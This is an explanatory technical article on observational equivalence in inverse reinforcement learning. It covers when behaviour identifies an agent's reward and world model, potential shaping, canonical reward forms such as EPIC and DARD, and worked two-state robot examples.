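# Choosing canonical representatives among observationally equivalent world models

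## What does it mean for two hypotheses about an agent to be observationally equivalent?

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they make the same predictions for every observation in a stated set of possible observations, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. Econometricians have used the idea since at least 1950. It now matters just as much in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goals from its actions. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, whether a person, a robot or a language model working on a task on its own.

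A hypothesis about an agent usually combines a goal with a world model, the agent's account of how the world works, including what each action would lead to. Behaviour is evidence about the two together, and many combinations fit the same behaviour. Someone who walks to the station every morning may need the train or may like the walk. Researchers often respond by choosing one hypothesis to represent all those that fit. What this reveals about the agent depends on the kind of choice.

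### The standard model of an agent

Most work on the problem describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), which give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. It also has a reward function r(s,a), which scores each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

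Take a small robot that is always in one of two places, a hall or a charging dock. At each step it can drift or it can seek the dock. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, gives two sets of transition probabilities for a process of this size. Applied to the robot, they are two world models, M and N, with these chances of being at the dock on the next step:

| Place and action | Model M | Model N |
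|---|---|---|
| Hall, drift | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Hall, seek | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Dock, drift | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Dock, seek | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Let the reward be 1 for every step that begins at the dock and 0 for every step that begins in the hall, with γ = 1/2. A policy π(a|s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

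V(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action once and following the policy afterwards, and the advantage is the difference that the one action makes:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over the next states s′

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Under model M the best policy is always to seek. Its value is 0.5 in the hall and 1.5 at the dock. Drifting once in the hall and seeking from then on has a Q-value of 0.45, so the advantage of drifting there is −0.05. At the dock the advantage of drifting is −0.15. Under model N the two values are about 0.57 and 1.52, and the advantages of drifting are about −0.19 and −0.10. All these numbers differ between the models, but seeking is the best action in both places under either model.

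### Equivalence is relative to what can be observed

Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) gave an early formal definition in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*. They called a full account of how data arise a "structure", and two structures equivalent if both generate the same probability distribution of the observed variables. Whether two structures are equivalent therefore depends on which variables count as observed.

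Suppose an observer can set the reward of each place at will and see which actions are best for the robot. Batra proves that the best actions are always the same in M and N, so the two models are equivalent for this observer. Seeking is best if the dock has the higher reward, drifting is best if the hall does, and either is best if the rewards are equal. This is because, in both models, seeking makes the robot more likely to end up at the dock than drifting does, from either place. The best action therefore depends only on which place has the higher value, if either does, and the values are always ordered the same way as the rewards.

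Now suppose the observer can also subtract 0.1 from the robot's reward whenever it seeks from the hall. Under M, seeking raises the chance of reaching the dock by only 0.1, which is worth about 0.05 to the robot, so it drifts. Under N, seeking raises the chance by 0.4, which is worth about 0.21, so the robot seeks, and the observer can now tell M from N. Batra shows that, in general, rewards that depend on the state alone leave the most world models indistinguishable, rewards that depend on state and action leave fewer, and rewards that also depend on the next state leave fewer still.

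A record of how often the robot takes each action can distinguish M from N without any fee. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the term "behavioural model" for the assumed link between an agent's reward function and its policy. One common behavioural model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), so mistakes that lose more expected reward are rarer. With β = 10 and the original reward, a robot with model M seeks 62% of the time in the hall and 82% at the dock, while a robot with model N seeks 87% and 72% of the time. Rescaling the reward changes all four percentages, but M still seeks more often at the dock and N in the hall, so an observer who counts actions can tell them apart without knowing how much the dock is worth. This assumes that the robot's errors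 follow the Boltzmann formula.

Murjani and Patel (2026) distinguish two relations in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*. Two models of an environment are globally equivalent if they give the same probability to every possible history. They are equivalent relative to a policy if they agree on every history that policy can produce, which is a much weaker condition. In their example, a traveller in a maze sees "left" or "right" at each step and can either wait or run. One model stores the first signal and shows it again when the traveller runs; the other has no memory and flips a fair coin each time. While the traveller waits, both models produce fair coin flips. On each trip, the first model stores "left" or "right" with probability 1/2 each, so over many trips a traveller who always waits will reach every memory state of that model without gathering any evidence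 to distinguish the two models. A single run could provide that evidence. If the traveller waits, sees "left", runs and sees "right", the model with memory is refuted, because it gives that history probability 0 while the other model gives it 1/4.

If two models have prior weights w and w′, and both give the observed history the same probability L, then their posterior odds are wL / w′L = w/w′, the same as the prior odds at every sample size. Murjani and Patel point out that, from inside a single run, this looks the same as slow learning. They give the example of a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. The planner can never learn from the records whether lateness persists into the next period, although one shipment sent straight after a delay would test it. Someone who evaluates an AI system with a fixed list of prompts is in much the same position,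 with the system as the environment and the list as the policy.

### Classes, identified sets and invariants

A hypothesis's equivalence class contains every hypothesis observationally equivalent to it. Each hypothesis belongs to exactly one class, and richer observations split the classes into smaller ones. One change that keeps a reward function within its class is potential shaping, which shifts value between states without changing which actions are best. Causal models of a system fall into classes in the same way.

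A closely related concept is the identified set, which contains the hypotheses still compatible with unlimited data of a given kind under stated assumptions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes how economists use it. They first find the set that the data alone allow, then add assumptions in stages and report how much each one shrinks the set, so readers can see how much of the conclusion came from the data.

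The robot example shows how the identified set depends on the assumptions behind it. Suppose that the robot's reward function is unknown and fixed, and that seeking is its only best action in both places. If we assume that its reward depends only on where it is and that its world model is M or N, the identified set contains both models, each paired with every reward function that is higher at the dock than in the hall. Without the assumption about rewards, the set also includes hypotheses that only this assumption had excluded, such as a reward of 1 for seeking, wherever the robot is and wherever it ends up.

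An analyst can always get a unique answer by assuming enough. Koopmans and Reiersol therefore insisted that assumptions should come from prior knowledge of the subject, and possibly from simplicity, but never from the wish to identify something the researcher cares about.

An invariant is a statement or quantity that is the same for every member of an equivalence class. Koopmans and Reiersol likewise defined a characteristic as identifiable when it has the same value in all the equivalent structures that the assumptions allow. If the robot's rewards depend only on place, "The dock gives more reward than the hall" is invariant, but "The dock gives exactly 1 more" is not. Once rewards for actions are allowed, the first statement is no longer invariant either, because a robot that is rewarded for seeking may get nothing from the dock.

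Whether the remaining ambiguity is harmful depends on the application. Skalse and Abate say that an application tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if any two reward functions that the data cannot distinguish lead to the same result in that application. Any member of the class will do for copying the robot's behaviour in its present building.

### What "choosing a representative" can mean

The phrase covers three different operations, and confusion between them is a common source of overconfident claims about goals.

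A canonical form labels each class of equivalent hypotheses with one of its members, chosen by a fixed rule, much as 1/2 stands for 2/4 and 3/6. The oldest example in the theory of choice is utility. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) states the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns preferences between lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). The theorem has four axioms: any two lotteries are comparable, preferences have no cycles, small changes in probability cause no abrupt reversals, and mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion doesn't change which one is preferred. If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique up to replacing u by au + b, with a > 0.

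Consider an AI system that can fail at its task, hand the task to a person, or finish it. Suppose it is indifferent between a guaranteed handover and a gamble with a 70% chance of finishing and a 30% chance of failure. Utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 describe these preferences, and so do −5, 9 and 15. In every equivalent utility function, the handover lies seven tenths of the way from the worst outcome to the best. Setting the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 always picks the first description, which makes it easy to check whether two reports describe the same preferences. This choice of scale adds no information beyond what the system's choices already showed. The 0 does not mean that the system is indifferent to failure, and two systems with utilities from 0 to 1 may differ in how strongly they care about the outcomes.

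Reward functions can also have canonical representatives. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the logarithm of the policy, log π(a|s), as the representative reward for an agent that chooses by a softened form of maximisation. Equivalent rewards share a policy, so they all have the same representative, which reproduces that policy exactly. But this representative doesn't explain the agent's motives, because it rewards the agent for doing whatever it already does.

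Using a selection rule involves a stronger claim, that one member of the class is the best guess or the one to act on, perhaps because it is the simplest or because it matches what the designers intended. Preferring "the robot is after the dock" to "the robot is after seeking" is such a selection. It may well be right, but the grounds have to come from outside the observations that define the class. Treating a label as a guess can lead to errors. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a standard practice in economics of treating the reward of one chosen action in each state as known, often so that the rest can be calculated. They call this assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, even though they fit the observed behaviour perfectly, and predictions for a changed environment can fail.

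A maximal representative is the largest object in a class, reached by adding everything that leaves the predictions unchanged. Suppose a cautious gambler considers two possible chances of heads for a coin, 0.4 and 0.6, and judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff. Adding every chance in between changes none of those lowest payoffs, because they always occur at 0.4 or 0.6. The maximal set is therefore the whole interval, an example of a credal set in the theory of imprecise probability. The interval can label the class because expanding any equivalent set in this way gives the same interval. It also keeps all the possibilities, whereas a selection rule would keep only one. Some kinds of hypothesis have no maximal representative. For example, adding two reward functions gives a third reward function that does not contain the other two in any sense.

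### What behaviour can support

Under these definitions, behaviour supports a claim about an agent's goal only if the claim holds for every hypothesis in the equivalence class. The class has to be stated along with what produced it, since a claim can hold under one set of observations and assumptions and fail under another.

Observations that eliminate other classes can raise the probability of a claim that holds in most, but not all, members of the surviving class, so a Bayesian may find the test too strict. Such a claim may be a sensible bet. But what counts as "most" depends on the prior weights within the class, and by Murjani and Patel's result, more observations of the same kind do not change those relative weights. Anyone who makes the bet should therefore defend it with reasons for the prior.

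An auditor of an AI system has particular reason to be strict about which hypotheses count as equivalent. Levine observes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and that a drone with a harmless goal and a faulty map may still set the pizza down in traffic. Goals and beliefs both matter for safety, but many pairings of the two are consistent with the same behaviour. According to Skalse and Abate, a wrong account of a skilled performer's motives is acceptable when a developer wants to imitate the performer, but not when the aim is to learn the motives themselves.

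The auditor usually also cares how the robot will behave outside the test conditions. Suppose an engineer rewires the robot so that the two commands swap effects, and updates its world model to match. A robot rewarded for being at the dock will now choose "drift", while one rewarded for seeking will keep choosing "seek" and spend less time at the dock. Before the rewiring, an audit that recorded only the robot's best actions would have produced identical reports for the two versions.

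## How much does behaviour reveal about a reward function?

An analyst who knows an agent's environment perfectly and watches it forever can only narrow its reward function down to a class of functions that would all produce the same behaviour. The size of that class depends on how the agent turns rewards into actions. An agent that always takes a best action reveals the least about its reward function, because its behaviour doesn't show how much worse the alternatives were.

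### Optimal behaviour

Ng and Russell encountered the problem in 2000, in what Skalse and Abate describe as the first paper to introduce inverse reinforcement learning formally. They assumed that the agent always acts optimally and that the reward depends only on the state. A constant reward then explains any policy, because every action is optimal when every step earns the same amount.

As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Ng and Russell's selection rule was to choose the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from its alternatives. If rewards may also depend on the action, an even simpler explanation is a positive reward for the observed action in each state and zero for all others.

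The constant reward survives only because an optimal agent may break ties as it pleases. If the analyst assumes that the agent takes every optimal action some of the time, a robot that never drifts rules it out. A great many rewards still remain. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition, for rewards r(s,a,s′) that may also depend on the next state. A reward r₂ has the same optimal actions as r₁ if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

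E[ r₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality exactly when a is optimal under r₁. The expectation is over the next state s′, and Ψ turns out to be the optimal value function of r₂. The condition doubles as a recipe. Choose any Ψ, set the rewards of the optimal actions so that the two sides are equal, and give every other action less. With Ψ = 0 the robot gets nothing for seeking and any penalty at all for drifting, so penalties of 0.01 and 1,000 produce the same behaviour.

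### Potential shaping

One family of changes leaves far more than the best actions intact. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 as a way of giving a learning agent hints without changing its task. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward r by

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the added terms have the discounted sum

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

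Each intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the last one, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. Every path from s therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s), whatever the agent does along the way. It follows that

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s), V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s), A′(s,a) = A(s,a).

The advantages do not change, so neither does any policy that depends only on them.

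For the robot, let Φ be 0 in the hall and 2 at the dock, with γ = 1/2 as before.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to dock | 0 | 1 |
| Dock to hall | 1 | −1 |
| Dock to dock | 1 | 0 |

Under world model M, where seeking leads to the dock half the time from either place, the Q-values of the best policy are:

| Place and action | Original Q | Shaped Q | Advantage under both |
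|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, drift | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Hall, seek | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Dock, drift | 1.35 | −0.65 | −0.15 |
| Dock, seek | 1.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

No record of their actions can distinguish the original robot from the shaped robot. The original robot is rewarded for being at the dock. The shaped robot gets a reward of 1 for arriving, −1 for leaving and 0 for staying, so it gets more reward if it starts in the hall.

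The derivation doesn't use the transition probabilities, so shaping preserves behaviour in every environment with the same discount factor. Adding a constant to every reward is usually a form of shaping, since a potential equal to c everywhere changes each reward by −(1 − γ)c. The exception is tasks that can end, because the potential must be zero in a terminal state. In those tasks, a bonus for every step before the end isn't shaping, and it gives the agent an incentive to delay the end.

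### Redistribution over successor states

When rewards may depend on the next state, they can also vary without affecting behaviour through what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. For an agent that plans by expected return, only the average reward of an action matters, so reward can move from one possible next state to another as long as the average under the transition probabilities stays the same. In model M, a robot that drifts in the hall ends up at the dock with probability 0.4 and otherwise stays in the hall. The original reward for drifting is 0 in either case. Changing the reward to −3 if the robot reaches the dock and 2 if it stays in the hall keeps the average at 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 2 = 0.

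Shaping shifts the Q-values, whereas redistributing reward across next states leaves them unchanged. Redistribution also allows any reward for transitions that cannot occur. If rewards depend only on state and action, this freedom disappears because the reward cannot vary with the next state.

### What each kind of data determines

A Boltzmann-rational agent reveals much more than an optimal one, because the frequency of its mistakes depends on their cost. For any two actions a and b,

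log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = β[ A(s,a) − A(s,b) ].

For the robot with model M and β = 10, the seeking rates of 62% and 82% given earlier have log-odds of about 0.5 and 1.5, and dividing these by β gives the advantages, 0.05 and 0.15. If β is also unknown, only the ratio of the advantages can be recovered, which is part of the later question of whether beliefs and goals can be told apart. The reward cannot be constant, because the robot would then seek half the time.

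Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards give the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and successor redistribution. The same condition holds for maximum-causal-entropy agents, even though the two kinds of agent generally behave differently under the same reward. A maximum-causal-entropy agent maximises its reward plus λ = 1/β times the entropy of its choices, which measures how evenly it spreads probability across actions. It accounts for its own future randomness, whereas a Boltzmann-rational agent rates each action as if it would act optimally from the next step on.

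For the maximum-causal-entropy agent, and for rewards that depend on state and action, Cao and colleagues write out the whole class:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Every function v of the state gives a reward function that produces the policy π and has v as its value function, and no other reward functions produce π. With n states and k actions, a reward function has nk entries, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The n missing numbers are the values v(s). Setting them all to zero gives the logarithm of the policy, one of the possible representatives described in the previous section.

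Skalse and colleagues extend the catalogue to judgements about trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. People's comparisons of trajectories are a common source of training data for AI systems. Under the usual model, the log-odds that a person prefers one trajectory to another are proportional to the difference in total reward between the two.

| What the analyst observes, without limit | What the data leave open |
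|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy | Potential shaping; successor redistribution |
| The exact total reward of each full trajectory | Shaping with zero potential in all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps |
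| Preferences between lotteries over full trajectories | The same as for noisy comparisons, plus positive rescaling |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards of impossible steps; positive rescaling; in some environments, any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero |

The telescoping sum explains most of the differences between the rows. Shaping lowers the total of a full trajectory by Φ(s₀), which cancels in a comparison if all starting states have the same potential. A fragment that stops at sₙ also gains γⁿΦ(sₙ), which does not cancel. The analyst learns more from noisy comparisons than from noiseless ones, because the error rate shows how large a difference is as well as its direction, which is all a perfect ranking shows.

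These results assume unlimited data and a correct model of the noise. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational. An optimal agent may also never enter some of the states it could reach, and its behaviour is then consistent with almost any rewards there that would not make entering the better choice.

### When the remaining ambiguity matters

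Even if infinitely many rewards fit the data, the ambiguity is harmless when they all give the same answer for the application, as they do when the goal is to copy the robot's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues write f(r) for the data that a reward r would produce and g(r) for the answer the application needs. The application tolerates the ambiguity if f(r₁) = f(r₂) always implies g(r₁) = g(r₂).

This lets us rank sources of data by ambiguity. One source is less ambiguous than another if it splits the rewards into finer classes. Anything computed from a source is at least as ambiguous as the source itself, so processing Q-values cannot recover information about the reward that they lack. Some sources cannot be ranked against each other. Redistribution changes the total rewards of trajectories but not Q-values, while some shaping changes Q-values but not those totals. Using both sources therefore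 leaves a smaller class of possible rewards than using either alone.

Nearly all the ambiguities in the table are harmless when computing an optimal policy for the environment that produced the data, except those left by noiseless comparisons. Suppose that an episode lasts one step, and that the agent can take either an outcome worth x or an even gamble between outcomes worth 0 and 1. Noiseless comparisons of the outcomes give the same ranking whether x is 0.4 or 0.6, but the gamble is the better choice only if x is 0.4.

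Tolerance fails when the environment's transition probabilities change. Suppose that an action leads to one next state with probability p and otherwise to another, and that p becomes q in the new environment. If the rewards for these two transitions are x and y, the data fix only their average, px + (1 − p)y. When q differs from p, the analyst can choose x and y to keep that average and make qx + (1 − q)y any number. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any number of states, the old data place no limit on the expected reward in the new environment wherever the transition probabilities differ.

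The true and redistributed rewards both fit the robot's behaviour in model M perfectly, but they lead to different actions in model N. The redistributed reward for drifting in the hall averages 0 under M. Under N, where drifting leads to the dock with probability 0.2, it averages 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 2 = 1. Drifting is only about 0.19 worse than seeking under the true reward, so a planner using the redistributed reward would drift in N, where seeking is optimal under the true reward. M and N differ for three of the four combinations of place and action, and only the expected reward for seeking at the dock is the same in both.

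Skalse and colleagues point out that a result this strong depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. Transfer can still fail when the reward cannot vary this way. Averaged over next states in M, the shaped reward from the earlier table is 0.4 for drifting and 0.5 for seeking in the hall, and −0.8 and −0.5 at the dock. If these four numbers are used as the reward in N, drifting again becomes the best action in the hall. The original shaped reward, which depends on the next state, would have transferred without error. The canonical forms in the next section fix the potential by a rule, which makes equivalent rewards easier to compare but does not determine which reward to act on in a new environment.

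### Agents whose preferences change with time

All of this assumes that agents discount exponentially, by the same factor at every step. Hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), seems to fit people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

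An agent can respond in three ways. A resolute agent sticks to the plan and exercises. A naïve agent buys the membership expecting to use it, but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it doesn't buy the membership.

For softmax versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate show that behaviour determines the reward up to a generalised form of shaping, which again shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount. This shaping has no simple formula, so the analyst has to compute it backwards from the end of an episode, and the result depends on the transition probabilities. For resolute agents, the exact class of rewards that produce the same behaviour is still an open question.

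Skalse and Abate prove that if two discount functions give different weights to the next step, then for every reward there is another that predicts the same behaviour under one discount function and different behaviour under the other. This holds in almost any environment where episodes have a bounded length, because the environment only needs one non-terminal state that the agent can make more or less likely by its choice of action.

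One such partner for the naïve gym-goer assigns 1 to buying, −2 to exercising and 2 to the benefits. At the outset buying is still worth 1, and at the gym exercising is still worth −2 + 2/2 = −1, so a softmax agent behaves exactly as before. If the person instead discounted exponentially with γ = 0.9, they would exercise under the original reward, where exercising is worth −16 + 27 = 11, but go home under the partner, where it is worth −0.2. An unused membership is equally consistent with someone who wants to be fit but gives in to the moment and someone who just likes signing up.

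### A second environment

Changing the environment can also supply evidence. Cao and colleagues consider two maximum-causal-entropy agents with the same reward r(s,a) and the same known λ, but with different transition probabilities, p and q, or different discount factors, γ and δ. They call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equations

w(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) w(s′) = u(s) − δ Σ q(s′|s,a) u(s′) for every s and a

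have no solution in which w and u both vary from state to state. In a value-distinguishing pair, the two policies together determine the reward up to an additive constant, provided that any reward fits both.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition intuitively. Each side of the equation is a potential-based shaping term, averaged over next states. Identification fails if the analyst can get the same altered reward by shaping the original with one potential in the first environment and another in the second.

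Models M and N pass the test. Let d be the value of w at the dock minus its value at the hall, and let e be the same difference for u. Seeking instead of drifting raises the chance of ending up at the dock. From the hall, the increase is 0.1 in M and 0.4 in N, and from the dock it is 0.3 in M and 0.2 in N. Subtracting the equations for the two actions therefore gives 0.1d = 0.4e at the hall and 0.3d = 0.2e at the dock. Both hold only if d = e = 0, so w and u are constant.

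The theorem is less useful in practice when the two environments are nearly alike, because the equations are then close to degenerate and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. The theorem also requires the reward to depend only on state and action. If the reward can depend on the next state, shaping preserves behaviour in every environment with the same discount factor, so observing more such environments cannot remove the ambiguity. For the same reason, the ambiguity does not affect predictions of behaviour in other environments with that discount factor.

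*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to any number of experts and to transition probabilities that the analyst knows only approximately. It also proves a negative result for exogenous variables, which evolve regardless of what the agent does. For example, a delivery robot's choices cannot reveal whether it enjoys sunshine if none of them affect the weather.

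Stronger assumptions about the reward can replace the second environment. If the reward depends only on the state, Cao and colleagues show that one policy determines it up to a constant if and only if, for every non-constant function of the state, the action affects the function's expected next value in at least one state. The robot meets this condition. In the hall, the advantage of 0.05 must equal γ (0.5) times 0.1 times the difference in value between dock and hall, so the difference is 1. The advantage of 0.15 at the dock gives the same difference, since 0.15 = 0.5 × 0.3 × 1, and the reward must be exactly 1 higher at the dock than in the hall. The agreement between the two calculations is a partial test of the assumption, since most policies would have given two different answers.

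A popular algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, relies on the same restriction. It trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's steps from a learner's, while the learner tries to fool the classifier. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that with deterministic transitions and perfect training, the method recovers the log-probabilities of the expert's actions, log π(a|s), which the analyst could have estimated directly from the expert's choices. Recovering the reward itself also requires that the reward depend only on the state and that the states be suitably connected and covered by the data.

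A known deadline can also help, because an agent with one step left has little future to weigh against its immediate reward. Cao and colleagues assume that the reward stays the same over time, that the final reward is known, and that the agent can reach every state in exactly one step fewer than the deadline allows. Each available action sequence gives a vector of the discounted time spent in each state. Under these assumptions, the policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if these vectors span as many dimensions as there are states.

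### Repeated tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let the analyst vary the task. A person has a private reward θ(s), such as a concern for safety, that stays the same across tasks. Each task adds a known reward R(s), and the person acts optimally for the sum. Amin and colleagues prove that two private rewards lead to the same optimal policies in all such tasks if and only if they differ by a constant. If they differ by anything else, the analyst can set R to cancel one of them. A person with that private reward is then indifferent between all actions, while a person with the other will prefer some actions to others in a suitable environment. Setting the private reward of one reference state to zero removes the constant.

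An analyst who can choose the tasks can find a person's private reward θ by binary search. In each task, the analyst adds a known reward R to θ, and in each state s the person can stay or move to a reference state where the total reward is zero. Staying shows that θ(s) + R(s) is at least zero, and leaving shows that it is at most zero. The analyst then adjusts R and repeats, for all states at once. If every private reward lies between −1 and 1, eight tasks narrow each one to an interval of width 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. In general, the number of demonstrations needed for an accuracy of ε grows like log(1/ε). Optimal behaviour normally doesn't reveal the scale of a reward, but here the analyst can measure it against the known reward R.

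Often the analyst cannot choose the tasks. The same task might recur forever, so θ may never be identified. Amin and colleagues instead limit the number of mistakes. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Whenever its policy falls short by more than ε, the person demonstrates a better one, which rules out half of the ellipsoid. With d unknown rewards, the algorithm makes at most order d² log(d/ε) mistakes, and no algorithm can guarantee fewer than order d log(1/ε). An assistant can therefore become reliable without learning exactly what the person wants.

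In an intermediate case, the analyst can choose R but not the environment. Each policy has a list of the discounted shares of time it spends in each state other than the reference state. Identification is possible if these lists vary in every direction, meaning that the matrix of lists has rank d after their average is subtracted. The guaranteed error is inversely proportional to the variation in the direction in which they vary least. If all policies spend the same discounted share of time in some state, no choice of R will reveal the reward there.

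### General state spaces

Most of these theorems assume finitely many states, which suits a robot in two rooms better than one with a camera. Work from 2026 relaxes the assumption. Kang states the result for maximum-causal-entropy agents with finitely many actions and possibly continuous states: two bounded rewards give the same policy if and only if they differ by Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] for some bounded function Φ. He credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar's work of 2002 in econometrics, as well as to Cao and colleagues. With λ = 1, each reward satisfies log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s). If two rewards share a policy, subtracting one equation from the other gives

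r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)], with Φ = V₁ − V₂,

and nothing in this step requires the states to be finite in number.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend identifiability results to Borel state and action spaces, which include practically any continuous quantity a robot could measure or control. They also show that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. Their error measure scales each direction by the curvature of the loss function, which depends on how much changing the reward in that direction alters the advantages. Potential shaping leaves the advantages unchanged, so the curvature in those directions is zero and more trajectories do not reduce the uncertainty there.

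## What does a canonical form for rewards achieve?

With a canonical form, an analyst can compare two reward functions and see only the differences that affect which policies they favour. Comparing the raw numbers can mislead badly. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large constant changes its values greatly without changing which policies it favours. A tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but favour opposite policies.

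### Scale and shift

The simplest canonical form comes from Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider rewards that depend only on the state, and count two rewards as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states. Under this definition, equivalent rewards differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. To label a class, Amin and Singh subtract the smallest reward and divide by the range:

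(R(s) − min R) / (max R − min R).

Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) in four states become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), and a constant reward becomes zero everywhere.

Amin and Singh call this ambiguity "representational" because the two lists differ only in their units and no experiment could separate them. They call ambiguity "experimental" when observing the agent in another environment would distinguish the rewards. An experimenter who is free to choose any transition probabilities can remove experimental ambiguity with a logarithmic number of experiments, unless the agent's reward is constant.

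Dividing rewards by their range suits agents that act optimally. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, the scale of its reward affects how often it makes mistakes, and the division removes that information. It also exaggerates differences between agents that are nearly indifferent between outcomes. For example, rewards of (0, 0.001) and (0.001, 0) become (0, 1) and (1, 0). *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) describes a similar problem in econometrics, where dividing by a coefficient that may be close to zero distorts the distances between models.

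### EPIC and DARD

When rewards may depend on the action and the next state, potential shaping creates many more equivalent rewards. Researchers have proposed three distances that account for this. Each converts both rewards to a canonical form, normalises their size, and measures how far apart they are.

The oldest is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave and colleagues, 2020). Let m(s) be the average reward of a step from state s when the action and the next state come from fixed distributions that ignore the environment's dynamics, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. The canonical form is

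C(r)(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

Shaping changes r and the sum of the terms in m by equal and opposite amounts, so C stays the same. For example, the robot's original reward is 1 for each step that begins at the dock, and its shaped copy uses a potential of 2 at the dock. With uniform distributions, the original has m = 0 in the hall and m = 1 at the dock, while the copy has m = 0.5 in the hall and m = −0.5 at the dock. For a step from hall to dock, C is 0 + 0.5 − 0 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the original and 1 − 0.25 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.25 for the copy. For both rewards, C is 0.25 on every step that ends at the dock and −0.25 on every step that ends in the hall.

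EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over randomly drawn steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for rewards that match up to scale to 1 for exact opposites. The rewards need no separate normalisation because ρ does not depend on scale. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this distance is a pseudometric, so it can be zero for two functions that differ numerically.

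Since EPIC ignores the dynamics, it evaluates rewards on steps that may never occur. A learned reward can be wildly inaccurate there, because its training data contained no such steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced DARD, which draws next states from the transition probabilities:

C(r)(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + E[ γr(s′,A,S″) − r(s,A,S′) − γr(S′,A,S″) ].

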